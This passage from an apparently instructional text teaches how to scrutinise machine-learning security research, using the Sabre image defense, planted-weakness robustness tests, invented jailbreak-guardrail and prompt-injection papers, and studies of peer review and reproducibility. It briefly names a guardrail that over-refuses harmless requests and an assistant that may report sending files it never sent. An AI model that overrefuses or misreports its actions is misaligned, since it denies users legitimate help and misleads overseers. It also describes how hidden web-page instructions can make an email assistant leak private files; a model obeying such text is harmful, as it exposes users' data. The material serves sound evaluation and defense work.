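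Google's security staff take a similar view of the company's products. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company can't solve prompt injection once and then forget about it, because both the attacks and the AI systems keep changing.

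## How to read a paper as an attacker would

A reader can start a security paper with the quick checks and leave the code until last. Sabre, the image defense with the impossible result at a budget of 0.5, is a good real example because its designers' replies to criticism are public.

### Restate the claim and the attacker

The first step is to rewrite the main claim so that an experiment could prove it false. "Our filter is robust" might become "someone who knows how the filter works and sends 1,000 messages gets at most 50 of them through". The later steps all depend on the rewritten claim, and some papers don't contain enough information to write it. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) cites Carlini's 2020 complaint about InstaHide, a method for training models on private data. Its designers called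 it private without defining privacy, so no attack could count as breaking it.

A skeptical reader also checks what a paper means by its technical terms. The Sabre paper called its defense "virtually as robust against adaptive attacks as it is against weak attacks". Carlini (2024) reports in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that Sabre's designers had never tried an attack built for it. They explained that by "adaptive" they meant choosing the most suitable existing attack for each image, which makes the claim much weaker.

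The next step is to write down what the attacker wants, knows and can do, because this determines which evidence is relevant. A threat model should let an attacker with more access do anything that one with less access could do. Sabre's designers said that attacks that don't use gradients were outside their threat model, which covered only attackers with full access. Carlini replied that an attacker who can compute a gradient can also choose not to use it.

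The reader should also ask whether an attacker would use the paper's method when an easier one works. Carlini, looking back on his best-known attack paper, wrote that in many real situations an attacker can make very large changes to an input or send an entirely new one. Researchers study small changes because they are harder for the attacker, so an attack that succeeds under that limit should also succeed without it. But a defense that stops small changes may do nothing against large changes or new inputs.

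### Check the numbers and the attacks

Checking for impossible numbers takes minutes and can save reading the rest of the paper. If a model is more accurate under attack than without one, the other figures from the same experiments are doubtful too. Sabre's designers agreed that the solid grey argument was "theoretically sound" but replied that no particular attack was guaranteed to find such images. That is true, but it means their figure measured how the defense performed against the attacks they chose, not its worst case.

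A language model can help with this step. Carlini gave GPT-4 a published checklist and screenshots of the Sabre paper, and it correctly explained two of the impossible results. But he had pointed it to the relevant passages, so this doesn't show that it would have found them on its own. Sabre's designers objected that such models make factual errors, but Carlini had checked the answers himself.

If the numbers are possible, the reader looks for the strongest attack in the paper, because the defense can be no more robust than that attack shows. A long list of attacks may contain only one idea under several names, so its length matters less than whether anyone designed an attack for this defense, and whether the success rate was still rising when the attack stopped.

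A quick search for attacks on similar defenses is also worthwhile. The Sabre paper compared its results with those of ME-Net, which also processes images before classifying them. Other researchers had broken ME-Net two months after its publication in 2019. Sabre's designers knew this but didn't mention it in their paper or try a similar attack on Sabre.

The reader then checks what information the defense received. In an earlier example, a guardrail seemed far better when evaluators gave it the original harmful request instead of the disguised one. The revised Sabre code that Carlini prints takes a value called "eps", the usual name for the perturbation budget, and uses it to decide how coarsely to round each pixel. This is an ordinary setting if it is fixed in advance for each kind of image, but if it changes with the budget of each attack in the test, the defense has information that no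 real attacker would supply.

### Check the comparison

A measurement made in good faith can still mislead because of its grader, its baseline, its sample size or a drawback for ordinary users that nobody measured. Baselines are often the easiest to check, because a competitor's own paper usually gives its results. The Sabre paper reported that attacks succeeded over 70 percent of the time against adversarial training on MNIST at a budget of 0.3. Carlini gives the correct figure as 11 percent. Sabre's designers explained that they had trained the competing model against a 7-step attack instead of the usual 40-step one. The weaker training may explain the gap, but it also made Sabre's improvement look much larger. For a privacy attack, the equivalent check is whether someone could do as well without querying the model.

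The reader next lists how the test differs from a deployed system: what happens to the input before it reaches the model, what other checks there are, how many tries an attacker gets, and what the attacker sees after each one. The reader also notes whether each difference helps the attacker or the defender, since some make attacks easier. The altered stop signs mostly failed on real cars, while a public copy of the model helped the attack on Gmail's file scanner.

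### Open the code where it decides the result

Reading code takes the most time, so it makes sense to read only the part that produces the main number. For a defense, that is usually the code that computes the attack's gradient and the code that decides whether an attack succeeded. The Sabre paper said repeatedly that the whole defense was differentiable, meaning that an attacker could compute its gradient directly. But the code replaced part of that gradient with a crude approximation, which readers could not have learned from the paper.

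The second version of Sabre contained a rounding function that was supposed to have a useful slope. Carlini plotted it and found that the slope pointed the wrong way almost everywhere, so an attack that followed it moved away from the errors. In a fourth version, released in June 2024, the supplied attack raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 100 percent, although the paper had reported 93 percent. When Carlini flipped the sign of the attack's step size, accuracy fell to 4 percent.

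Two readers will catch more problems than one if they work independently. For their audit of language model research, Evertz and colleagues first tested their written guidelines on a few papers. Two reviewers then read each paper without seeing each other's judgments, and discussed their differences only afterwards. A reading group could easily do the same.

### An invented defense paper

The following paper is invented. It presents a guardrail that "protects language models from jailbreaks" and reports that the attack success rate fell from 62 to 3 percent on 100 fixed prompts. A published attack program generated the prompts with its default budget and no information about the guardrail. The researchers tested the guardrail on one model, and another language model graded the answers. The paper doesn't report how many harmless requests the guardrail refused.

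A falsifiable version of the claim is that someone who knows how the guardrail works and keeps trying will rarely get a harmful answer from any model it protects. The reported numbers are possible. Since 62 prompts worked without the guardrail and only 3 worked with it, the guardrail stopped at least 59 of those 62.

With $k$ successes in $n$ trials and $\hat p = k/n$, Wilson's 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is

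$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For 3 successes in 100 trials, this gives 1.0 to 8.5 percent. (The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, would put the lower limit below zero.) For 62 in 100 the interval is 52 to 71 percent, so chance can't explain the fall. But the interval covers only the uncertainty from testing 100 prompts instead of many more of the same kind. It doesn't account for prompts that a different attacker would write, and if the program used the same few tricks throughout, the interval is too narrow even for prompts of the same kind.

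The omissions could hide much larger problems:

- The attack program optimised its prompts against the model and ignored the guardrail. Attacks designed for a defense have often succeeded where fixed ones failed, so the 3 percent may say little about an attacker who knows the guardrail is there.
- At the default budget, the program may have stopped too early. A graph of successes against the number of queries would show whether more effort was still paying off.
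- The guardrail may do less for other models. One that already refuses most harmful requests leaves it little to add, while a more capable one may understand disguised requests that the guardrail can't.
- The grader may count any answer with a warning in it as a refusal. A guardrail that only added warnings to harmful answers would then seem to work. If the grader was wrong about just 5 of the 97 failures, the true rate on these prompts would be 8 percent. One person could read all 97 answers in an afternoon.
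- The guardrail may refuse far too much. One that blocked 95 percent of all messages at random, without reading them, would also cut the success rate from 62 to about 3 percent.

The random blocker is an extreme case, but the paper's results don't rule it out. Sending a few hundred ordinary requests through the guardrail would do so. Because harmless requests greatly outnumber attacks in most products, refusing even 2 percent of them could affect far more customers than attackers.

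At most, the evidence shows that adding the guardrail to one model lowered the attack success rate on 100 prompts from 62 to 3 percent (95 percent interval 1.0 to 8.5), according to one automatic grader. A published program wrote those prompts at its default budget, without taking the guardrail into account. The result is worth reporting, but it doesn't support the paper's claim to protect language models from jailbreaks.

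### An invented attack paper

This paper, also invented, reports that instructions hidden in a web page made an email assistant send private files to a stranger in 45 of 50 trials. The researchers built the assistant themselves from a downloadable model, wrote 200 versions of the instructions with full access to that model, and reported the most successful version.

One real success is enough to prove that the attack is possible, so the reader first checks whether any success was real. If the grader only searched the assistant's answer for the words "file sent", the assistant may have claimed to send files without doing so. The outgoing mail would show whether it sent them. The reader also compares the results with a baseline, the same task without the hidden instructions, because the assistant may sometimes send files to the wrong person anyway.

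The sample size matters only for estimating how often the attack works. If it worked in 45 of 50 trials, the 95 percent Wilson interval for its success rate is 79 to 96 percent. That range is too optimistic if the researchers used the same 50 trials to choose the best of 200 versions of the attack. In that case, they should have tested the chosen version on new trials.

The researchers had full access to the model, so the reader needs to know whether the instructions also work on a product whose model the attacker can't inspect, and whether that product asks the user before sending a file. The reader should also check how much work the attack takes, including writing 200 versions of the instructions and getting the victim's assistant to open the page. The experiment shows that an attacker can make this assistant leak files, but nobody has yet measured the success rate on fresh trials.

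A paper can describe a real attack and still be weak research. *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, a blog post by a program committee member, says only 2 of the 20 papers the reviewer handled were accepted. Many reported previously unknown vulnerabilities but read more like technical write-ups than scientific papers. This is one person's account, but it is a reason not to treat a paper's rejection as evidence that the vulnerability isn't real.

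### Fair limits to suspicion

A flaw in a test removes evidence for a defense but doesn't prove that the defense fails. The invented guardrail might resist every attack anyone tries. A reader may reasonably expect it to fail, because so many similar defenses have, but should write "the paper doesn't establish this" until someone has broken it.

A defense with a known weakness can still be worth publishing. A post on the blog of SIGARCH, a society for computer architects, criticises reviewers who treat security as something a system either has or lacks. It argues that they should mainly ask whether a defense improves on the best existing ones under the same threat model. This standard is sensible, but it only works if researchers attack the new defense and the existing ones equally hard, which did not happen in the early comparison of PixelDefend with adversarial training.

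Critics make mistakes too. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a 2025 refutation that first claimed an image defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere wasn't robust. The critics then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims.

Anyone who claims a break should check that the altered inputs are within the permitted limits and fool the complete defense. When Carlini attacked the third version of Sabre, he removed a line of code while searching for altered images and put it back before measuring accuracy. In his earlier attack on the CIFAR-10 version, he used a model he had trained himself because the designers hadn't been able to provide theirs. They replied that the defense needed different settings, which was a fair reason to test again. He did so the day they released their model, and the attack worked. Sending the altered inputs to the designers is another good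 check. Carlini did this for the fourth version, but says the designers were unwilling to test them.

Critics should also contact the authors before publishing. Carlini sent Sabre's designers his list of evaluation flaws and printed their full reply. Readers learned from it how the designers had defined "adaptive" and why their baseline was so weak. Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to check that authors know about the objections and have had a proper chance to answer them. They would also reject critiques that only pick at minor details, and ask critics to discuss the research rather than the people who did it.

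A critic can give authors a chance to respond without giving them a veto. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a published paper has the authority of peer review while a critical blog post doesn't, so authors can deny the problem until people lose interest.

### What peer reviewers catch

One could test peer review directly by inserting weak attacks and bad baselines into machine learning security papers and counting how many the reviewers notice. The closest experiment comes from medicine. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. On average, reviewers found 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

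If each of three reviewers independently had a 30 percent chance of noticing an error, all three would miss it about 34 percent of the time. In practice, they would miss a larger share on average, because some errors are much harder to spot than others. Training made little difference in the BMJ experiment. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research, later reviewed ten studies and found that training may make reviewers slightly better at detecting errors.

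In 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of them (23 percent), compared with 35 percent expected by chance. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

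Many of the papers were borderline, and the committees differed mainly in how much they liked them, so these figures don't measure missed errors. But sometimes one committee found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. The conference rejected four papers for a "fatal flaw" after one of the two committees had recommended acceptance.

Security reviewers may not be looking mainly for errors. In *Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system*, Soneji, Kokulu and colleagues (2022) asked 21 reviewers for leading security conferences how they judge papers. Nineteen mentioned novelty and nine mentioned correctness, though the other twelve may have thought correctness too obvious to mention. The reviewers gave 52 different reasons for rejecting a paper, including a missing attack model and tests under conditions that favor the method. They know about these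 problems, but the interviews can't show how often they catch them.

Automated checking finds many errors that reviewers miss, but mostly not the kind an attacker would look for. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. The system flagged an average of 4.66 per paper. The researchers examined 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 263 (83 percent), most of them fairly minor. In a separate test, the system found 60 percent of the mistakes the researchers had inserted into papers. They told it not to comment on experimental design, so it could pass a security paper that had no arithmetic errors but used only one, far too weak attack.

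Reviewers also turn down good work. One conference rejected Carlini's best-known attack paper for having "no real insights", but the paper later became one of the most cited in computer security. Acceptance or rejection by a leading conference is therefore weak evidence of whether a defense works.

In 2026, NeurIPS added a track for reproducibility studies, which its *MLRC 2026* describes as the first dedicated track for such work at a major machine learning conference. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* welcomes studies that confirm a result, fail to reproduce it, or test whether it holds more generally. Tests of generality matter for security because rerunning a weak attack may perfectly reproduce a misleading result. The track covers papers published since 2025 at leading machine learning conferences and journals, so a study of Sabre wouldn't qualify, because Sabre appeared at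 a security conference in 2024.

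## How to write without fooling oneself

The people who design a defense usually want it to work, and they decide when to stop attacking it. Another week of attacks can only lower the robust accuracy they report. Carlini and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that "you must not fool yourself—and you are the easiest person to fool". They add that attacks very often fail only because the researchers made a correctable error in applying them.

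### Decide in advance what would count as failure

Before the first experiment, researchers can write down the threat model, the measure of success and the result that would make them give up the claim. The designers of a spam filter might agree not to call it robust if an attacker who knows how it works gets more than 5 percent of 500 messages through. Without that rule, they could call 12 percent a substantial improvement, or switch to a measure that makes the filter look better.

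Researchers can make this commitment public by preregistering the study. As *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) explains, they post their hypotheses, experimental design and planned analysis on a website that records the date. They then follow the plan as closely as they can and report any departures. The practice comes from clinical trials. In some versions, reviewers also assess the plan.

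In security research, the plan should specify the data, the grader and the attacker's limits, but in a defense paper it should leave the attack open. An attack isn't fully adaptive if its designers can't change it in response to what they learn. Trying extra attacks does no harm if the designers count every input on which any attack succeeded, because extra attacks then can't make the defense look better. Attack papers need more caution, because researchers who try many versions of an attack need to test the best one on new targets.

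Researchers should plan to test a defense against an attacker who knows about it. Carlini and Wagner included an unaware attacker in their 2017 study of ten detectors, but only to show that some detectors failed even then. According to Carlini and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner now regret not making that purpose explicit and discourage researchers from citing the study to justify testing only against an unaware attacker.

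### Attack until more effort stops helping

Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps in an attack. If the longer attack succeeds more often, the original was too short. They also recommend plotting the success rate against the perturbation budget, increasing the budget until the attack succeeds on every input. These checks show when designers have stopped too early, as the ensemble defense's designers did when they ran their main attacks for only 10 steps.

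But a flat curve is good evidence only if the attack can find errors in the defense being tested. Against the defense that rounds pixel values, for example, a simple gradient attack returns the original image after 10 steps and after 10,000, so its success rate stays at zero.

Researchers should hold back some attacks until a defense's design is final. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a defense only with the attack used to train it, even if that is the strongest attack known. For malware or spam, researchers can also hold back the most recent months of data. If they change the defense in response to a held-back attack, they need a new attack for the final test.

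### Controls with known answers

A control is a case in which the researchers already know the right result, so a wrong result exposes a fault in the test. Several are cheap:

- Attack the same model without the defense. If the attack fails there too, its code is probably broken.
- Run a new attack on a defense that other researchers have already beaten.
- Fix the random numbers in a randomized defense. The attack should then succeed, since nothing unpredictable stands in its way.
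- Try at least 10,000 random changes to each image. They should succeed less often than the real attack.
- Give the grader harmless inputs. It should report no successful attacks.

In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) applied controls of the last kind to published code for confirming software flaws with language models or agents. In 20 of 30 tests, the code still reported the flaw in a repaired version of the software. In 7 of 19 tests, it reported the flaw when given a harmless input. Overall, the code recognised 60 percent of real cases and raised a false alarm on 55 percent of the others, which is hardly better than guessing. The samples are small and Chen calls the results exploratory, but a reader who only ran the code and saw the expected message would not have noticed these errors.

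### Planting a weakness for the attack to find

When an attack works on an undefended model but fails on the defended one, the defense may have removed the errors or only hidden them from that attack. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a control that helps distinguish the two. The evaluator alters the defended model so that an error certainly exists, then checks whether the same attack finds it.

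Most image classifiers turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and their last layer chooses a class from weighted sums of those features. Let $f^*$ be everything before the last layer. The test keeps $f^*$ and replaces only the last layer. For each test image $x_c$ and perturbation budget $\epsilon$, it has five steps:

1. Make a group of "inner" images, consisting of $x_c$ and random variations of it that differ by less than $\xi\epsilon$, where $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1.
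2. Make a group of "boundary" images that differ from $x_c$ by exactly $\epsilon$, the most the threat model allows.
3. Compute the features of all these images and train a new last layer $g$ to answer 0 for inner images and 1 for boundary images.
4. Check that $g$ is right about every one of them. If it isn't, skip this test image.
5. Run the paper's original attack on the new classifier, starting from $x_c$, and record whether it finds a permitted image with the answer 1.

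The new classifier is $h(x) = g(f^*(x))$. For every boundary image $x_b$,

$$h(x_c) = 0, \qquad h(x_b) = 1, \qquad d(x_c, x_b) = \epsilon,$$

where $d$ is the size of the change. Each boundary image is therefore a successful attack within the budget. The attack doesn't receive these images and has to find one, or another like it, by its usual method. The test score is the share of test images on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95.

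The test works because $f^*$ still contains most of what made the original defense hard to attack. If a defense rounds every pixel, $h$ rounds them too, so its slope is also zero, and a simple gradient attack returns $x_c$ unchanged and scores zero. That attack's failure against the original defense is therefore no evidence that the defense works. Zimmermann and colleagues also scale the outputs of $g$ to the range of the original last layer's outputs, because very large or very small outputs can defeat a weak attack on their own.

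They also run an attack that guesses at random, with about as many tries as the real attack. If guessing succeeds almost as often, the planted errors are too easy to find, and a high score is only weak evidence that the real attack is effective.

### What the planted weaknesses revealed

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses, and eleven failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

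For a defense by Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack scored 0.04, so it missed the planted error in 96 percent of cases. This led Zimmermann and colleagues to inspect the code. Some layers of the network rescale their values using running statistics, which should stay fixed during testing. The code let them change, so the model behaved differently while under attack. When the researchers froze the statistics and increased the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the score rose to 1.0, and robust accuracy fell from the reported 60.15 percent to at most 1 percent.

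A defense with a detector needs two versions of the test, because an attack has to fool the classifier and get past the detector. In the regular version, the detector accepts all the planted images. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this version if the detector rarely rejects anything in the altered task. The inverted version therefore plants images that the detector rejects, and the attack must find one of them. An attack that takes the detector into account should pass both versions.

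The other newly broken defense, by Yang and colleagues, had a detector. The original attack ignored it and scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack that targeted the classifier and the detector together. It scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99 percent to below 12 percent.

### What a pass or a failure means

Two flawed evaluations passed the planted test. In one, the attack worked, but the researchers had set it to move the model away from its own first answer rather than from the correct one. When the model had already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test can't catch this flaw because the altered model's first answer is correct by construction. In the other evaluation, random guessing found the planted errors more than 75 percent of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't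 make the test harder.

A failed test doesn't prove that the defense is weak either. It also doesn't invalidate a successful attack, because the errors an attack finds are real even if it misses too many others to support a claim of robustness. The paper's abstract describes the stronger attacks as passing, but its results section reports that four of the thirteen scored below 0.95, and those four had still beaten the defenses.

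Researchers can also make the test harder by placing the dividing line between the two groups closer to the boundary images, which leaves fewer errors for the attack to find. When Zimmermann and colleagues did this for one defense, two weaker attacks scored lower while a stronger one kept a perfect score. They recommend starting with the hardest setting and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds, then comparing the attack with random guessing. Designers who want to pass could make the test too easy, so they should publish the settings and the score from random guessing along with their own score.

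The test suits classifiers with a simple last layer. Zimmermann and colleagues expect designers of other systems to write their own versions. A team testing a language model guardrail, for example, could make a copy that deliberately lets through any request phrased as a cooking recipe. If the team's automated search never finds this opening, its failure to get past the real guardrail is weak evidence that the guardrail is secure.

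### Playing both sides

Designers who alternate between attacking and repairing a defense learn which of their assumptions matter. While defending, they may think mostly about how a detector recognises altered images, but to attack it they have to ask how an image could avoid detection. The original evaluation of the detector by Yang and colleagues left out that question. Nasr and colleagues advise academic researchers to spend some time trying to break a new defense by hand, since its designers are often best placed to find its weaknesses. They also recommend releasing the code and a simple way to send prompts to the defended model, so that other people can easily try to break it.

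Each repair fits the defense more closely to the attacks its designers thought of. The last round of attacks should therefore come from someone who took no part in the earlier ones. If the designers then change the defense, they need another round, because the success rate was measured on the old version.

| Who attacks | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The designers | They know every detail and can start at once | A break costs them their result, and they may repeat the assumptions behind the design |
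| A separate team in the same organization | It can have full access and a reward for each break | Its employer may limit its time or what it can publish |
| Outside evaluators | They bring new ideas and gain from a break | They may lack access, and may count a break that the threat model excludes |

Outsiders have repeatedly beaten defenses that withstood their designers' own attacks, but this is only indirect evidence that designers and attackers should be different people. The outsiders came later, knew that similar defenses had failed and often chose which ones to attack. A fair comparison would give designers and outsiders the same defense, tools and number of hours. Until someone runs that comparison, a sensible compromise is for designers to attack first, because this takes little effort, and for someone who benefits from breaking the defense to attack last.

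### What to put in the paper

Writers should report the queries, computing time, human work and access an attack needs. Without this information, readers can't distinguish a practical attack from one that only a well-funded laboratory could carry out. Writers should also report the defended system's accuracy on ordinary inputs, because a defense can protect a system by making it less useful. If the defense rejects suspicious inputs, a graph should show how many harmless inputs it rejects at each threshold.

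Reporting exact model versions lets other people repeat the test on the same system. Listing failed attacks helps those people avoid wasted work and lets readers judge how hard the designers tried to break the system.

Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to release their code, the trained model they tested, installation instructions, and a single command that runs the whole defense on one input. The command helps because designers usually write code to process thousands of inputs quickly, while an outsider first needs something simple and correct. In the 2018 study of nine image defenses, the researchers spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them.

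Released material can still stop working over time. FICS's *The Reproducibility Revolution* (2025) describes a study of website cookies that won an award for its code and data. When other researchers tried to repeat the study, 14.9 percent of the original web addresses no longer worked.

Researchers should also admit where they fell short of their own standards, because readers can't allow for an omission they don't know about. The guide *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* tells anyone reviewing the literature to publish the full record of their searches, then acknowledges that its own search record is missing.

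The claim itself should cover no more than the test did. Here is an invented sentence from an abstract:

> MailGuard makes AI assistants immune to prompt injection.

Suppose the designers tested one assistant on 200 simulated tasks. They could write this instead:

> In 200 simulated email tasks, an attacker who knew how MailGuard works and could make 800 attempts per task got one assistant to obey hidden instructions in 31 tasks with MailGuard (15.5 percent, 95 percent interval 11 to 21) and 168 tasks without it (84 percent). The assistant completed 71 percent of ordinary tasks with MailGuard and 74 percent without it.

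"Immune" covers every assistant and every attacker, even one who makes a million attempts. The new version specifies the attacker's knowledge and budget, and includes the downsides for ordinary users. The paper should also give the assistant's exact version and say whether the attack was still improving after 800 attempts. MailGuard still looks useful, since it stopped about four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

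### Has the advice worked?

Adaptive tests of image defenses became standard around the time Carlini and colleagues published their guidelines in 2019. The guidelines can't be the only cause, because the change had begun in 2018. The 2020 study of thirteen defenses showed that adaptive testing didn't guarantee reliable results. It didn't compare papers that followed the guidelines with similar papers that didn't, so it doesn't measure the guidelines' effect.

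Researchers can also complete a checklist without doing what it asks. At the top of their 2019 checklist, Carlini and colleagues warn against following it mindlessly. A revised version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers that checklist point by point. Many of the answers describe real tests, including an attack designed for that model. But the answer to "State a precise threat model" mostly lists components that the defense doesn't have, such as a detector. It doesn't specify the attacker's goals, knowledge or capabilities.

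Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers overlooked the lessons of image research when they moved to language models, and they consider adaptive testing of language model defenses worse than it was in image research a decade earlier. This could explain some of the continuing errors, and it fits the widespread use of static test sets. It can't explain the errors in Sabre, a 2024 image defense, because the guidelines were written for image research.

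Workload is another explanation, because attacks on language models are slow, expensive and hard to tune, and the best ones often require people. In *Security of Machine Learning*, Biggio, Carlini and colleagues report that two speakers at a July 2022 seminar said a lack of automatic testing and debugging tools made the existing guidelines hard to apply systematically. The planted-weakness test helps with this, but only for systems it fits.

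Speakers at the seminar also blamed incentives. The two who wanted better tools said the pressure to "publish or perish" favours quantity over quality. Another complained of superficial reviews. Top security conferences had rejected one of his papers four times, each time partly because reviewers said it lacked details about the data, although these were in the appendix. A working group added that getting permission to test a real product can take months, and that the company may change the product before the experiment ends. It cited four papers on weaknesses in real systems, each with fewer than 60 citations at the time.

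These are participants' opinions and don't show how much each cause contributes. Incentives are probably the most widespread cause, since designers of both image and language model defenses gain from a high score. But a flattering result doesn't prove that the designers were careless or dishonest, because almost any bug in an attack, even an honest mistake, makes the defense look stronger.

### Does checking the code help?

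Many conferences now have committees that check the artifacts (code and data) behind accepted papers. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the practice began at a software engineering conference in 2011. Committees award badges to artifacts that are available, that run, or that reproduce the paper's results.

*Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examined 744 papers that used machine learning, published at four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. About 60 percent came without code. The code for 56 percent of the others didn't run after up to an hour of setup and debugging, so only about 18 percent of all the papers had working code.

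In 2020, one of the conferences introduced a committee to check artifacts. This made no statistically significant difference to how often papers had code available, but artifacts that the committee checked worked more often than others. Selection may explain part of the difference, because submission is optional and researchers with working code have more reason to volunteer. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) cites the study as finding no significant improvement in availability or functionality, but omits that the checked artifacts worked more often.

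A larger study, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025), compared two conferences that had committees with two that didn't. It covered 2,009 papers from 2013 to 2023 on many security topics. About 10 percent had an artifact that ran, and 3.9 percent had one that reproduced results to within 10 percent of the published figures. The 3.9 percent figure is low partly because some researchers released a tool without the paper's experiments, and such a tool couldn't count as reproducing them.

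WiSec, one of the two conferences with an artifact evaluation committee, did about as well as the two without one. At the other, ACSAC, the committee evaluated over 90 percent of artifacts, and 40 percent of artifacts ran. Artifacts that had gone through ACSAC's committee were significantly more likely to run. Having a committee is apparently not enough, and high participation may matter more, but two conferences are too few to be sure.

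Even a perfect artifact evaluation committee would miss many of the errors that matter in security because, as Olszewski and colleagues noted in 2023, faulty code can faithfully reproduce a false result. Committees also usually start work after the conference has accepted the paper, so a failed check doesn't affect acceptance. They could also ask for a control, such as a planted-weakness test, to check whether the attack can find a weakness at all.

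More thorough checks take time. The 2023 study needed about eight person-years, or two to three working days per paper. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) uses that study's results as an answer key to test whether language models can do some of the work.

### Plans and corrections

Preregistration addresses a different problem by letting readers see when researchers have changed their goal. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) cites workshops that NeurIPS held on it in 2020 and 2021. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) argues that it could help language research but warns that it "does not guarantee high-quality research". These are reasons to try preregistration, but they don't measure its effect on security papers. A preregistered study can still use a weak attack. Some registries also let researchers keep a plan private, so a team could register several and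 reveal only the one that fits its results.

Errors will still get into print, and researchers disagree about how to correct them. Carlini knows that two equations in his best-known attack paper are wrong but has left them there. The errors are trivial and don't affect the results. He sees a paper as a record of what its authors did at the time, and would alter it only for something as serious as a retraction. A dated correction published beside the original would preserve that record and warn readers.

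Bugs in evaluation code can matter far more, as the drop from 60.15 to at most 1 percent showed. Many are ordinary programming mistakes, which is a reason to correct them without blame. Fear of public embarrassment gives designers a motive to deny a bug or quietly replace the code, whereas expecting credit for a correction gives them a motive to look for the bug themselves. This argument about incentives would need testing too. A useful correction would give the old and new results, identify the affected version of the code, and add a control that would have caught the mistake.
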